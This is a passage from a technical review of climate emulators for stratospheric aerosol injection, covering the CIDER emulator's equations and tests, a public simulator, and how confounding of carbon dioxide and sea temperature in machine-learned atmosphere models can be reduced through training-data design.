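The numbers in the following calculation are illustrative. They give roughly a degree of cooling for 12 million tonnes a year, which is about what CESM2 gives. Take β = 0.02, α = 0.09 and γ = 0.01. An injection of 12 million tonnes a year is 1 million a month, so q = 1 and the layer decays at a rate of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 per month. After ten months, about 37% of a month's contribution is left. After a year of steady injection the optical depth is

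A(12) = 0.02 × (e^(−0.1) + e^(−0.2) + … + e^(−1.2)) = 0.02 × 6.64 ≈ 0.13

The optical depth levels off at 0.02 / (e^(0.1) − 1) ≈ 0.19. If the injection doubles to 24 million tonnes a year, q is 2, the decay rate rises to 0.11, and the optical depth levels off at 0.04 / (e^(0.11) − 1) ≈ 0.34, which is about 80% higher.

### From optical depth to global temperature

The surface takes much longer to respond than the aerosol layer does, because the ocean stores so much heat. CIDER represents this with the formula for heat diffusing into an infinitely deep slab, known as semi-infinite diffusion:

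h(t) = (μ/τ) · [ 1/√(πt/τ) − e^(t/τ) · erfc(√(t/τ)) ]

μ is the final change in global temperature for each unit of optical depth, and τ is a time scale in months. The complementary error function, erfc, is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows. (The published equation arranges the constants slightly differently. In this form, μ is exactly the final response to a steady forcing of one unit.) A second convolution adds up the effects of all earlier months:

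y(t) = Σ h(j) · f(t − j), for j = 1 to t

For an injection latitude, f is the optical depth that its injections have added. For greenhouse gases, which have their own μ and τ, f is their forcing in watts per square metre.

If the optical depth stays at A, the sum is close to

y(t) = μA · [ 1 − e^(t/τ) · erfc(√(t/τ)) ]

Suppose that μ is −7 °C per unit of optical depth, that τ is 48 months and, as a simplification, that the layer reaches an optical depth of 0.19 at once. The final cooling is 7 × 0.19 = 1.33 °C. The surface has cooled by 57% of that (0.76 °C) after 4 years, 74% (0.99 °C) after 16 years and 82% (1.09 °C) after 36 years. After 400 years, 6% of the cooling is still to come. This slow response is why Farley and colleagues prefer training runs of at least 35 years for temperature, though much shorter runs would do for optical depth.

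CIDER calculates rainfall, in millimetres a day, using the same equation with separate values of μ and τ. Because it calculates rainfall directly from the forcing rather than from temperature, it can reproduce the extra loss of rainfall that comes with reflecting sunlight.

### From one number to a map

Pattern scaling turns each global figure into a map:

Y(place, t) = y(t) · P(place)

P is a fixed map of the local change per unit of global change. The method works for warming because the main regional contrasts keep roughly the same proportions as the planet warms. Land warms more than ocean, for example, and the Arctic warms more than the tropics. It works badly where those proportions change over time, as they can when ocean currents shift.

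CIDER has eight maps for each variable, one for each injection latitude and one for greenhouse gases. The final step adds them:

ΔT(place, t) = y_ghg(t) · P_ghg(place) + Σ y_lat(t) · P_lat(place), over the seven latitudes

Suppose greenhouse gases have warmed the planet by 1.0 °C since the injection began, and the injection has cooled it by 1.0 °C, so the global mean hasn't changed. A region where the greenhouse map has a value of 1.6 and the injection map 1.3 still warms by 1.6 − 1.3 = 0.3 °C. If the injection moved to another latitude, the 1.3 would change, and so would the region's net warming.

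Each of CIDER's eight parts keeps a fixed pattern but grows and shrinks separately over time, so the combined map can change shape. This makes CIDER more flexible than pattern scaling with a single map. But CIDER combines greenhouse gases and ordinary air pollution into one forcing, so its greenhouse map has to cover both. A future with a very different mix of the two would probably need a new map.

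September sea ice in the Arctic needs an extra step, because ice cover can't fall below zero or rise above one. For each grid cell, CIDER uses an S-shaped curve:

ice fraction = b + L / (1 + e^(k(T − T₀)))

T is the temperature of the surrounding region relative to 1850–1900, T₀ is the temperature at the midpoint of the melt, k sets the steepness of the melt, b is the cell's minimum ice fraction, and L is the difference between its maximum and minimum fractions. With illustrative values of b = 0.05, L = 0.9, k = 2 and T₀ = 3 °C, cooling the region from 4 °C to 3 °C raises the ice fraction from 0.16 to 0.50. Cooling it from 2 °C to 1 °C raises the fraction only from 0.84 to 0.93.

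### The training runs

Most of CIDER's numbers come from experiments in which the parent model's injection at a single latitude jumps from zero to 12 million tonnes a year in 2035 and stays there for 35 years, while greenhouse gases follow a middle-of-the-road scenario. The sudden start gives a clear signal. The rise in optical depth determines α and β, and the slower fall in temperature determines μ and τ. The map comes from the average of the last 20 years.

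A run with only one injection rate can't determine γ, so Farley and colleagues used runs that inject equally on both sides of the equator, or at the equator itself, and increase the amount as greenhouse warming grows. They had to assume that the optical depths from the two hemispheres add up, which earlier work had found to be a good approximation.

For CESM2, the two kinds of run total roughly 1,100 simulated years. Temperature and rainfall together need only 53 fitted numbers and 16 maps, so there is a lot of data to fit each number. But every run uses the same background scenario, and none lasts longer than 35 years.

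### Testing it on a balanced deployment

Farley and colleagues first tested CIDER on CESM2 runs they had left out of the training set. These runs simulate injections at 15° and 30° in both hemispheres. A controller, an algorithm that adjusts the injections each year, holds the global temperature at a target and keeps the cooling even between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles.

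For a target of 1.0 °C above pre-industrial, CIDER's typical error was 0.01 in optical depth, 0.075 °C in global temperature and 0.01 mm a day in global rainfall. CESM2's year-to-year variation is 0.12 °C and 0.015 mm a day. If those figures describe single runs, the average of three runs would vary by about 0.07 °C and 0.009 mm a day by chance, so CIDER could hardly have matched temperature and rainfall more closely. CIDER's 20-year average sea ice fraction was mostly within 0.05 of CESM2's. The largest errors were near the ice edge, where the fraction changes sharply over a short distance.

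CIDER was less accurate for the other two targets, cooling the planet 13% too little when the target was 1.5 °C and 8% too much when it was 0.5 °C. The temperature runs used for training all injected 12 million tonnes a year, so CIDER is most accurate near that amount. γ accounts for optical depth levelling off, but μ is constant, although in CESM2 the cooling per unit of optical depth changes with the amount injected.

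CIDER matched UKESM1's temperature and rainfall well in the balanced run, but probably because two errors cancelled. Its optical depth was too high, and its response to optical depth was too weak. Farley and colleagues warn that the errors might not cancel in an extended projection. They could spot the problem because each step of CIDER produces a number they can compare with UKESM1's. A network that predicted temperature directly from the tonnes injected would have shown only the good final match. For this reason, they recommend caution about replacing CIDER's parts with machine learning, though a network that also output optical depth would allow the same check.

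A balanced deployment is also an easy test. The controller keeps the temperature close to its target, and the proportions injected at each site change slowly, so an error in one latitude's map can mask an error in another's. Scaling up the cooling map from the 1.5 °C run by a single factor predicted the 1.0 °C run about as well as CIDER did.

### Testing it on three uncoordinated actors

Farley and colleagues therefore designed a deployment that no single map could represent. Three actors inject at different latitudes, start in different years and pursue different goals:

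| Actor | Latitude | Start | Goal | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60°N | 2035 | Return the Arctic to its 2020 temperature | Phases out as Actor 2 cools the planet |
| 2 | Equator | 2040 | Return the global mean to its 2000 level | Reaches 13 million tonnes a year, then stops in 2053 |
| 3 | 30°S | 2042 | Return the north–south temperature difference to its 2035 level | Later coordinates with Actor 1 |

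A year after Actor 2 stops, Actor 1 brings back half its Arctic capacity, 4 million tonnes a year. It starts injecting at 30°N in 2058 and matches Actor 3's injections at 30°S by 2065. Farley and colleagues do not claim that this scenario is likely. They used CIDER to choose the injection amounts, then ran CESM2 three times with exactly those amounts and no controller to correct the result.

The test is harder because the mix of latitudes keeps changing. Nearly all the sulphur is injected at 60°N at first, then most of it at the equator, and finally it is split between 30°N and 30°S. CIDER has to predict the strength, speed and spatial pattern of the response to injection at each latitude separately. It also has to predict the temperature without a controller keeping CESM2 close to a known target.

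CIDER followed CESM2 closely in global optical depth, global and Arctic temperature, and global rainfall, including the sharp warming after 2053. Farley and colleagues show these results only as graphs. They give error figures only for the balanced run, so the 0.075 °C and 0.01 mm above don't apply here. The sea ice test also used the balanced run.

CIDER was least accurate on the temperature difference between the hemispheres. It reproduced the rises and falls, but its Northern Hemisphere was too warm and its Southern Hemisphere too cool throughout. This error matters because the difference influences where the tropical rain belt lies, and Actor 3 was injecting specifically to control it. Farley and colleagues suspect the cause is changes in ocean circulation that CIDER doesn't represent.

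The result is good evidence that CIDER can combine injection latitudes and timings that did not appear together in its training data. But parts of the scenario resemble that data. The training runs all begin with a sudden start to injection, and in a nearly linear emulator a sudden stop has the same effect with the sign reversed. Actor 2's peak of 13 million tonnes is also close to the 12 million used in training. The test covers one scenario in one parent model, CESM2, so it measures only the gap between CIDER and CESM2.

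### The same temperature targets with a different ocean

The last step of CIDER assumes that responses can be added together and that each map stays fixed. A longer experiment in the same parent model casts doubt on both assumptions. In *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios*, Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz (2026) started from a pre-industrial climate, raised carbon dioxide by 1% a year for 150 years, and used injections to prevent the warming.

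Two of their simulations had the same three targets: the global mean temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the temperature difference between the equator and the poles. Both could inject at the same four latitudes, 15° and 30° in each hemisphere. They differed only in whether the controller started with an estimate of the injections needed for all three targets, or for the global mean alone, with yearly corrections for the other two.

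Both simulations held their targets, but the first injected sulphur mostly at 15°S, while the second came to inject it mostly at 30°N and 30°S. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north at the surface and returns cold water at depth. It weakened in the first simulation, though more slowly than with carbon dioxide alone, and kept its strength in the second.

Lee and colleagues attribute the split to a feedback. When the circulation weakens, it carries less heat north and the northern hemisphere cools. The controller responds by moving injections south, where they do less to support the circulation. When the circulation stays strong, it warms the north, so the controller injects more there, which helps keep the circulation strong. A small initial difference can therefore grow into two different climates. The first simulation ended with warmer northern subtropics, colder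 high latitudes, and more drying in the North Atlantic and south-west Europe than the second.

With four injection sites and three targets, more than one mix could meet the targets even in a perfectly linear climate, so finding two solutions doesn't by itself disprove linearity. But both controllers used the same rules for dividing sulphur among the sites, and the designers of those rules expected only one mix to satisfy all three targets. In a linear climate, the yearly corrections should have brought the two simulations to roughly the same mix.

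CIDER would distinguish between the two strategies because it has a separate map for each latitude. Those maps include some of the ocean's response, since the currents also changed during the training runs. But each map is an average over years 16 to 35 after a sudden start. If a user entered the injections from the first simulation, CIDER would predict North Atlantic cooling in fixed proportion to each latitude's global effect. In CESM2, that cooling also depended on a circulation that weakened over many decades, so CIDER would miss the gradual change in the pattern. A user who relied on CIDER to find injections that meet the three targets would also get no sign that the outcome could depend on the state of the ocean.

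A smaller version of this problem appears in CIDER's balanced test, where the most notable temperature error was in the North Atlantic. Farley and colleagues attribute it to the training runs, in which sudden cooling affects the circulation sooner than a gradual deployment would. They suggest giving the circulation its own map and time response in a later version. That would correct the timing, but the emulator would probably not reproduce two lasting states unless its response could also depend on the strength of the circulation.

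These long simulations are an extreme case. By the end, the injections were offsetting 5.1 °C of warming, about five times the cooling in CIDER's temperature runs. Lee and colleagues ran each simulation only once, in one model, and don't know whether other models would behave the same way.

They also tried a more realistic 35-year case starting in 2035. The original experiment, ARISE-SAI-1.5, injected about 60% of the sulphur at 15°S and roughly 20% each at 15°N and 30°S. A modified controller met the same temperature targets with about 40% at 15°S, 35% at 30°S and 25% at 30°N. The Atlantic circulation differed only slightly between the two, but surface temperatures in the North Atlantic differed by more than chance would explain, and tropical rain shifted south. Adding fixed maps therefore looks like a reasonable approximation for global temperature over a few decades and about a degree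 of cooling, but a weaker one for the North Atlantic and the tropical rain belt. Nothing in CIDER's training or tests supports using it for a century or more.

The long simulations also show that each tonne of sulphur cools less as the amount injected grows. Lee and colleagues found that each degree of cooling took 9.5 million tonnes a year in the first 50 years, 11.6 million in the next 50 and 13.4 million in the last 50. CIDER's γ would capture some of that increase. It is less certain that the emulator would capture the change in rainfall. By the end, the injections had offset about 175% of the increase in global rainfall caused by carbon dioxide, compared with 106% to 119% in the shorter experiments. The shorter experiments also include changes in pollution and land use, which may explain some of the difference, but a rainfall response fitted to one kind of scenario may not be accurate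 for the other.

### What CIDER leaves out

CIDER's output is monthly, but it has no seasonal cycle or difference between day and night. It also doesn't calculate how injection would change internal variability. A user can add realistic year-to-year fluctuations from a pre-industrial CESM2 simulation, but this assumes that neither greenhouse gases nor aerosols alter them. Farley and colleagues say that CIDER can't replace an Earth system model or be used directly in detailed impact studies. They recommend it for teaching, for choosing which scenarios to simulate in full, and for connecting to economic models.

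Some of that plainness came from peer review. The preprint, Farley (2025), *A Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for Scenario Space Exploration*, called the emulator "an invaluable tool". An anonymous referee asked for the abstract to state the emulator's limits, and pointed out that without seasons it can't simulate monsoons or be used to study food production and water resources. The referee also asked for "validation" to be replaced with "evaluation", since validation implies proof that a model works. The published version makes both changes. It doesn't fully meet the referee's further point that any real use would need several climate models and a probability distribution, because two parent models are too few.

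### The public simulator

Reflective's public web tool offers this method, but it doesn't use CIDER by default. Reflective's *Simulating the impacts of SAI deployment* (2025) describes how the default mode works. A simple global model called FaIR calculates the warming without injection, and the tool finds the cooling needed to reach the user's target. It then interpolates between three balanced CESM2 deployments, with targets of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 °C, to get the tonnes of sulphur dioxide and the regional maps. The tool treats changes in other quantities, such as the number of days above 35 °C, as proportional to the change in global temperature.

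The custom mode uses CIDER's method and lets a visitor choose how much to inject at each of the seven latitudes in each decade from 2035 to 2100. The maps show temperature and water availability (rainfall minus evaporation). Reflective's *SAI Simulator v1.3 Update* adds Arctic sea ice and lets researchers download the results.

Switching between the modes can change the result slightly even when the visitor changes nothing else, and the custom mode tends to give more cooling. This difference comes entirely from the emulators. Reflective attributes it to the default mode, which interpolates in a straight line between scenarios when the real relationship is curved.

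The tool also estimates the number of aircraft needed and the cost. It assumes that each aircraft carries 20 tons and flies ten times a day, at $2,223 to $2,987 per ton delivered. Injecting 12 million tonnes a year would then take about 165 aircraft and cost $27 billion to $36 billion a year. No existing aircraft can carry 20 tons to 20 km, and the cost estimate excludes environmental damage.

The custom mode goes beyond the evidence for CIDER by projecting 65 years, nearly twice the length of the training runs, which gives slow changes in the ocean more time to matter. Visitors also can't recreate Actor 2's sudden stop, because the tool draws a straight line between one decade's injection rate and the next. This turns an abrupt termination into a ten-year decline, which would make the warming afterwards look slower and milder than CIDER would calculate for a sudden stop.

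All the maps still come from CESM2. Reflective plans to add other models, and argues that model projections differ less for the effects of injection than for those of greenhouse gases. But Lee and colleagues note that when modellers gave CESM2 and UKESM1 the same kind of targets for global temperature and its gradients, CESM2 needed most of the sulphur at 15°S and UKESM1 needed most of it at 30°N and 30°S. A mix of latitudes that looks well balanced in the simulator might therefore cool the planet unevenly in another model.

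## Designing training simulations that separate causes

CIDER has a separate response for each injection latitude because most of its training runs injected at one latitude at a time. The training data for large machine-learned atmosphere models usually doesn't separate causes this way. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature rise together in the data, so a network can attribute the effect of one to the other. This is confounding, and a good score on held-out years doesn't rule it out.

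### Two causes that rise together

Take an invented rule for how much the air over land warms:

L = 1.3 S + 0.4 C

S is the warming of the sea surface in kelvin, and C is the number of times carbon dioxide has doubled. Suppose the sea warms by 2 K per doubling in every year of the training data, so that S = 2C. When L = aS + bC is fitted to those years, every pair of numbers with 2a + b = 3 fits perfectly. The table compares the true rule with three others that fit just as well.

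| Rule | A year like those in the record (S = 1, C = 0.5) | Warm sea, same carbon dioxide (S = 4, C = 0) | Cool sea, doubled carbon dioxide (S = 0, C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule: 1.3 S + 0.4 C | 1.5 K | 5.2 K | 0.4 K |
| Mostly carbon dioxide: 0.5 S + 2.0 C | 1.5 K | 2.0 K | 2.0 K |
| Only carbon dioxide: 3.0 C | 1.5 K | 0 K | 3.0 K |
| Only the sea: 1.5 S | 1.5 K | 6.0 K | 0 K |

The error of a wrong rule is

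(a − 1.3) × (S − 2C)

An emulator's error from confusing the effects of sea temperature and carbon dioxide is zero as long as the two keep their usual relation, so testing on more held-out years won't reveal it. The error grows in proportion to the departure from that relation.

Solar geoengineering departs from this pattern by design, because it cools the surface while carbon dioxide stays high. The last column shows a simplified version of that case, which omits the aerosol's own effects. The rule that depends only on carbon dioxide gives 3 K of land warming there because it ignores the effect of the cooler sea on the land. When the sea warms but carbon dioxide doesn't rise, the same rule predicts too little land warming. The +4 K test, which raises all prescribed sea surface temperatures by 4 K and leaves other inputs unchanged, can therefore expose a fault that would also matter for geoengineering.

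In the real record, sea temperature and carbon dioxide don't track each other exactly. El Niño warms the sea for a year without any change in carbon dioxide, which gives a fitting procedure some information for separating their effects. In a linear fit, the variance of the estimate of a is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the two inputs varied independently, where r is the correlation between them. This factor is about 5 for r = 0.9 and about 50 for r = 0.99, so in the second case the fit would need about 50 times as many years of data to reach the same precision as with independent inputs. Neural networks have the same difficulty. Many different networks match the record almost equally well, and details such as the architecture and the random starting weights partly determine which one training produces.

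### Two emulators with this fault

Clark and colleagues studied the problem in two of their group's earlier emulators. Both imitate SHiELD, a physics-based atmosphere model from the same US government laboratory as CM4. The group trained the first, ACE2-SHiELD, on SHiELD simulations of 1940 to 2020 with observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide. They trained the second, ACE2-SOM, on SHiELD simulations of settled climates with one, two and four times the carbon dioxide of 1997. Those simulations coupled SHiELD to a slab ocean, a layer of water that stores heat but has no currents.

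When Clark and colleagues held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level and let the sea warm as observed, ACE2-SHiELD's global air temperature rose by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020. SHiELD warmed much more, since the sea largely sets the temperature of the air near the surface. LUCIE-3D had the same problem as ACE2-SHiELD. ACE2-SHiELD got the stratosphere right in this test because temperatures there depend strongly on carbon dioxide, so giving carbon dioxide too much weight did no harm. In the +4 K test, ACE2-SHiELD warmed the air over the ocean only slightly and cooled the land.

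ACE2-SOM failed when carbon dioxide quadrupled abruptly. In SHiELD, the stratosphere cools from about 222.5 K to 215 K over some 60 days, while the lower atmosphere warms slowly along with the sea. ACE2-SOM's stratosphere settled in under 15 days and its lower atmosphere in about 90, at the temperatures of a climate that has had quadrupled carbon dioxide for years. Only the slab ocean, which has its own equation, warmed at the right pace. High carbon dioxide always came with a warm climate in the training data, so the emulator shifted the atmosphere to that climate too quickly.

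Of the usual idealised experiments, the one that abruptly raises carbon dioxide comes closest to geoengineering in its first months, because carbon dioxide is high while the sea is still cool. The resemblance is only partial, since nothing dims the sunlight and the sea eventually warms.

### Redrawing carbon dioxide at random

The remedy was to make simulations in which the two inputs vary independently. Clark and colleagues ran SHiELD nine times for five years each, after a three-month start-up period. All nine runs used the same sea temperatures, a repeating average year with a uniform warming of 1 K a year added on top. Every 30 days, each run drew a new carbon dioxide concentration from

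X = 2ⁿ · X₀

where n is a random number between −2 and 2, with every value equally likely. X₀ was the 1997 concentration of 363 parts per million in three runs, twice that in three more, and four times that in the last three. Carbon dioxide could therefore be anywhere from about 91 to 5,800 parts per million.

Drawing the exponent n at random makes sense because each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same forcing, so an even spread in n gives an even spread in forcing. The 30-day interval gives the stratosphere time to come close to its new temperature before the next draw. Carbon dioxide would never change this way in a real atmosphere, but a run contains about 60 draws, and within a run the sea temperature gives almost no clue to the carbon dioxide concentration.

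The first year of each run is the most relevant to geoengineering because it combines sea temperatures near today's with carbon dioxide that is often far higher than now. A typical geoengineering scenario falls inside the range of these runs for carbon dioxide and average sea temperature.

The new emulator's training set had 90 simulated years, compared with about 132 for ACE2-SHiELD and 120 for ACE2-SOM. A third of the 90 years came from the historical simulation, a third from the settled climates, and a third from six of the nine random runs. Clark and colleagues kept the other three random runs for validation and testing.

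They also changed the network. The new version is larger, includes random noise so that it can produce an ensemble, and has a correction that conserves energy. Any of these changes could have caused an improvement, so they trained versions with and without the random runs, and with and without the energy correction. They trained each of the four combinations twice, starting from different random weights. The versions without random runs got extra years of the ordinary data, so that all eight emulators trained on 90 years.

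### What the random runs fixed

In the +4 K test, the full version's map of the warming had a typical error of 0.22 K relative to SHiELD's. Its reflected sunlight, outgoing infrared, winds and very heavy rainfall also agreed well with SHiELD's. The version without random runs did clearly worse than the full version but better than ACE2-SHiELD, so the new network and the mixture of ordinary data helped somewhat.

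The milder test with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level barely separated the two. Even without random runs, the new emulator reproduced the surface warming reasonably well, though its stratosphere was too cold. A developer who stopped at that test might have concluded that the random runs weren't worth making.

Clark and colleagues then quadrupled carbon dioxide in 36 short simulations that started a month apart, so that averaging them would remove most of the weather. Only the versions trained with random runs matched the speed of SHiELD's response at every level of the atmosphere. The energy correction slowed the response a little, but not enough, in the version trained without random runs, and made little difference in the versions trained with them. In a ten-year simulation, the version trained without random runs never reached the right final climate.

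Evaporation was a harder test because its response varies by location. Over the first week, SHiELD's evaporation fell over most of the ocean and rose slightly over land. ACE2-SOM and the new version without random runs both predicted increases over most of the ocean. The full version reproduced SHiELD's pattern, with some extra noise.

The emulator also reproduced a quick loss of cloud. Within days of the quadrupling, SHiELD reflected less sunlight over most of the ocean, especially off the west coasts of Africa, the Americas and Australia, where low clouds are common. The emulator has no cloud variable, but its reflected sunlight fell in the same places. Carbon dioxide causes this loss directly, so the loss would continue even if geoengineering cooled the sea. Cloud brightening would target these same low clouds.

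Despite its extra ability, the new emulator was about as accurate as its predecessors on ordinary historical simulations and settled climates, apart from somewhat larger temperature errors near sea ice. It was also roughly unbiased for 2012 to 2020, years it hadn't trained on.

Clark and colleagues ran the emulator for 1,000 years in each of four settled climates. Three runs stayed stable, but the fourth failed in year 506 for reasons that remain unexplained. The north–south wind in the stratosphere fluctuated, the water there fell almost to zero within a year, and the global surface warmed by 1.6 K over about eight years. Their comparisons suggest that neither the random runs nor the energy correction is the main cause. Even one such jump in roughly 3,500 good years matters, because an ensemble of 100 runs lasting 35 years each covers the same total time. The jump also began in the stratosphere,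 where sulphur injection would act.

These tests measure only how well the emulator reproduces SHiELD, but they are the best evidence so far that the right training data can let an emulator separate two causes. The method required only 45 new simulated years.

### Leaving carbon dioxide out

Groups that train on a reanalysis can't make such runs. AIMIP instead barred carbon dioxide as an input, because a network could infer the date from its steady rise. Henn and colleagues add that the network could then learn when the big El Niños of the training years happened.

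Leaving out carbon dioxide removes it as a proxy for time, but the confounding moves to the other input, sea temperature. In the linear example, the rule becomes 1.5 S, which attributes the whole effect to the sea. Henn and colleagues note that sea temperature also has a trend, so models can still learn the effects of rising greenhouse gases through it, whether or not the sea causes them.

The resulting error may be small for land temperature, but it could be serious in the stratosphere, which cools as carbon dioxide rises. An emulator without carbon dioxide as an input could learn that a warmer sea goes with a colder stratosphere. If a geoengineering run then cooled the sea, the emulator would predict a warmer stratosphere, even though carbon dioxide had not fallen. The omission can also make an emulator miss part of the real warming trend, as it probably did for the AIMIP version of ACE2.

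### Hiding inputs during training

Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, tried to recover that lost trend under the AIMIP rules. At each training step, they replaced between 0 and 20 of the network's 44 inputs, chosen at random, with their long-term averages. Extra inputs marked which ones had been replaced. The network still had to predict every output, so it couldn't rely too heavily on any one input.

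Along with this change, they subtracted the global mean surface temperature from all 11 temperature fields before each step, gave the mean to the network as a separate input, and added it back afterwards. The network then had to predict only how each field differs from the mean, which changes less as the planet warms.

With both masking and subtracting the mean, the emulator underestimated the warming trend of 2015 to 2024 by 0.18 K per decade, compared with 0.28 K per decade when only the mean was subtracted. Adding masking also reduced the typical error in yearly global temperature over those years from 0.40 to 0.27 K. Without subtracting the mean, masking improved the trend slightly but raised the typical error from 0.30 to 0.51 K. The error in the atmosphere's total water also grew in those years, with or without subtracting the mean.

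Each of these figures comes from a single training run. As a check, Yermakov and colleagues trained five copies of a coarser emulator, and the combination again gave the smallest temperature errors.

Carbon dioxide was not an input, so the experiment doesn't show whether masking can separate its effect from that of sea temperature. There is good reason to doubt that it can, because masking adds no years in which the two causes changed independently. In the linear example, hiding C teaches the network to use 1.5 S, and hiding S teaches it to use 3.0 C. When both are visible, every rule with 2a + b = 3 still fits perfectly. Masking may push the network towards splitting the effect more evenly between the two causes, but an even split can be as wrong as any other.

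### Calculating the heating with physics

Another way to avoid the problem is not to use the network to estimate the effect of carbon dioxide. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* used a version of ACE that has no carbon dioxide input. Its training data came from a physics-based model with carbon dioxide fixed at the 2010 level and the same cycle of sea temperature repeated every year. Because neither had a trend, the network could not learn to attribute the effects of one to the other.

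At every six-hour step, the group ran a conventional radiation code twice on the emulator's atmosphere, once with the 2010 carbon dioxide level and once with a different level. They added the difference in heating to the emulator's temperatures and let the emulator continue. In the lower atmosphere the extra heating is about 0.1 K a day, much less than the heating from ordinary weather, so the group expected the network to handle it.

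Rainfall was the main test. The lower atmosphere loses heat as infrared radiation and gains most of it back when water vapour condenses. Extra carbon dioxide slows the loss, so less condensation balances it, and rainfall drops within days. Geoengineering that reflects sunlight would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so this effect would remain, which is partly why it reduces rainfall so much.

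The standard ACE got the sign wrong, predicting more rain when carbon dioxide increased. The group suspects that the network had learned to associate warmer air with more rain because the tropics are both warmer and rainier than the rest of the world. Weather in the training data warms one region while another cools, so the data contain no examples of a small, nearly uniform warming of the whole globe that would contradict this association.

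They then changed the architecture and kept the same training data. The standard network combines information from the whole planet to predict rainfall, while the new one uses only the column of air above each place and the columns next to it. The new network reproduced the direction and size of the parent model's global response at carbon dioxide concentrations from half to eight times the 2010 level. When the group trained the network's two parts one after the other instead of together, the response was the wrong size.

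The group also devised a test that needs no radiation code. It heats the lower atmosphere by h kelvin a day and cools the stratosphere by the same amount. The stratospheric cooling cancels part of the heating, which leaves a net

ΔR = 83.9 h watts per square metre

In the parent model, evaporation carries about 81% of the heat that passes from the surface to the air by evaporation and direct contact. If that share stays the same, condensation must fall by 0.81 × 83.9 h ≈ 68 h watts per square metre. Dividing by the energy that condensing water releases gives a drop in precipitation of 2.60 h millimetres a day, or 2.27 h if it all falls as snow and ice. For h = 0.1, precipitation should fall by 0.23 to 0.26 mm a day. Of the standard and modified versions of ACE, only the modified one produced a drop within this range. The test is useful because it requires only an energy budget, not a simulation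 of the unfamiliar case.

These results cover single months with the sea temperature fixed. Clark and colleagues note that nobody has shown the method works in long simulations where the sea can respond, and that it leaves out quick changes in cloud. For now, the method also makes a simulation nearly 50 times slower, because each step needs two calls to the radiation code. Each call took about 8 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the emulator's own step took 0.35 seconds on a graphics processor.

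The group deliberately left the radiation reaching the ground unchanged, to keep the land surface as it was in training. Sulphur injection would dim the sunlight there, so for a sulphate layer the physics would have to supply the change in that radiation as well as the heating in the air.

### Letting an optimiser choose the scenario

Clark and colleagues designed their random runs by hand. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* describes a way to have a computer design the training scenario. It starts with some arbitrary path of emissions and repeats four steps:

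1. Run a simple climate model on those emissions and train a small neural network on the result.
2. Test the network on a set of target scenarios.
3. Calculate how a small change in each year's emissions would have changed the test error.
4. Adjust the emissions in the direction that reduces the error.

The third step requires a climate model whose derivatives a computer can calculate, much as it does for a neural network during training. The team built one that covers carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide, sulphur and black carbon, and predicts only global mean temperature.

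A network trained on six standard scenarios of future emissions, in which gases and pollutants follow closely related paths, overestimated the cooling from sulphur. Training on a single optimised scenario gave a better emulator. When the targets covered many kinds of experiment, the median improvement across them was 53%.

The geoengineering-like test used G6sulfur, a GeoMIP experiment in which sulphur injection limits the warming in a high-emissions future. The network trained on standard scenarios followed the temperature well until the injection began, then predicted too little warming, as it would if it overestimated the effect of sulphur. A network optimised only for the standard scenarios failed in the same way, but the one optimised for all the targets followed the temperature closely throughout. It explained at least 96% of the variation in temperature on the geoengineering and single-cause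 experiments.

That success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the optimiser had adjusted the training scenario specifically to do well on the GeoMIP experiments. The sulphur was also ordinary pollution in unrealistic amounts, and a model of global mean temperature can't show whether the regional effects are right. The network also did well on several scenarios that the optimiser had not targeted, including some that pair greenhouse gases and air pollution in unusual ways, which is better evidence that it had separated their effects.

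The team also tested the method on a more detailed climate model, which divides the world into latitude bands. An emulator trained on two optimised scenarios was about 33% more accurate on a further set of policy scenarios than one trained on the six standard scenarios. But this test varied only carbon dioxide, so it doesn't show whether the method helps an emulator separate the effects of carbon dioxide from those of sulphur.

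In the optimised paths, carbon dioxide and methane still tended to move together, as did sulphur and black carbon, but the gases fluctuated quickly while the pollutants changed slowly. This difference probably helped the network distinguish warming agents from cooling ones. Optimisation also did better than a hand-made scenario with plenty of variation, except on idealised experiments such as the abrupt quadrupling. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the targets. If they are all ordinary emissions scenarios, the optimisation does not select for paths that would prepare an emulator for geoengineering.

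### What a training set for aerosol injection would have to vary

Clark and colleagues describe how to design such data for aerosols as an open question. The rest of this section is inferred from the results above, and the design it describes is untested.

The closest equivalent to their random runs would prescribe the aerosol layer directly, as a map of optical depth redrawn every 30 days. If the injection rate were redrawn instead, the effects of successive draws would overlap, because a real layer takes many months to build up after injection begins. A separate emulator, such as the first step of CIDER, could then convert tonnes of injected sulphur into optical depth.

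At least seven things would have to vary independently:

- Carbon dioxide, over a range wide enough to include any scenario of interest.
- Sea surface temperature, including its pattern. Clark and colleagues warmed every ocean by the same amount and never cooled any of them, while injection would cool some regions more than others.
- The amount of aerosol in the tropics and in each hemisphere, since layers with the same global mean can have different effects.
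- The height of the layer.
- The heat that the layer absorbs for a given amount of reflected sunlight. If every training run used the same particles, stratospheric heating and surface dimming would always rise together, and the network could confuse them just as ACE2-SHiELD confused carbon dioxide and the sea.
- Ozone, which also affects stratospheric temperature and which injection would change.
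- Air pollution near the ground, which many future scenarios reduce over the same decades in which injection would increase.

Before running any simulation that needs a lot of computing time, a modelling group could calculate how well each of these inputs can be predicted from the others. If R² is the share of an input's variation that the others explain, 1/(1 − R²) should be close to 1 for every input. Connolly's training simulation, in which the injection moves randomly, partly achieves this for location and amount.

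The computing time looks manageable. Counting the aerosol in three regions separately gives nine inputs, so the rule of thumb of ten runs per input would mean 90 runs. At five years each, that is 450 simulated years, or about four weeks at CM4's speed of 16 years a day. A model with detailed stratospheric chemistry would be slower. But far fewer than 90 runs might be enough, because each would contain about 60 draws.

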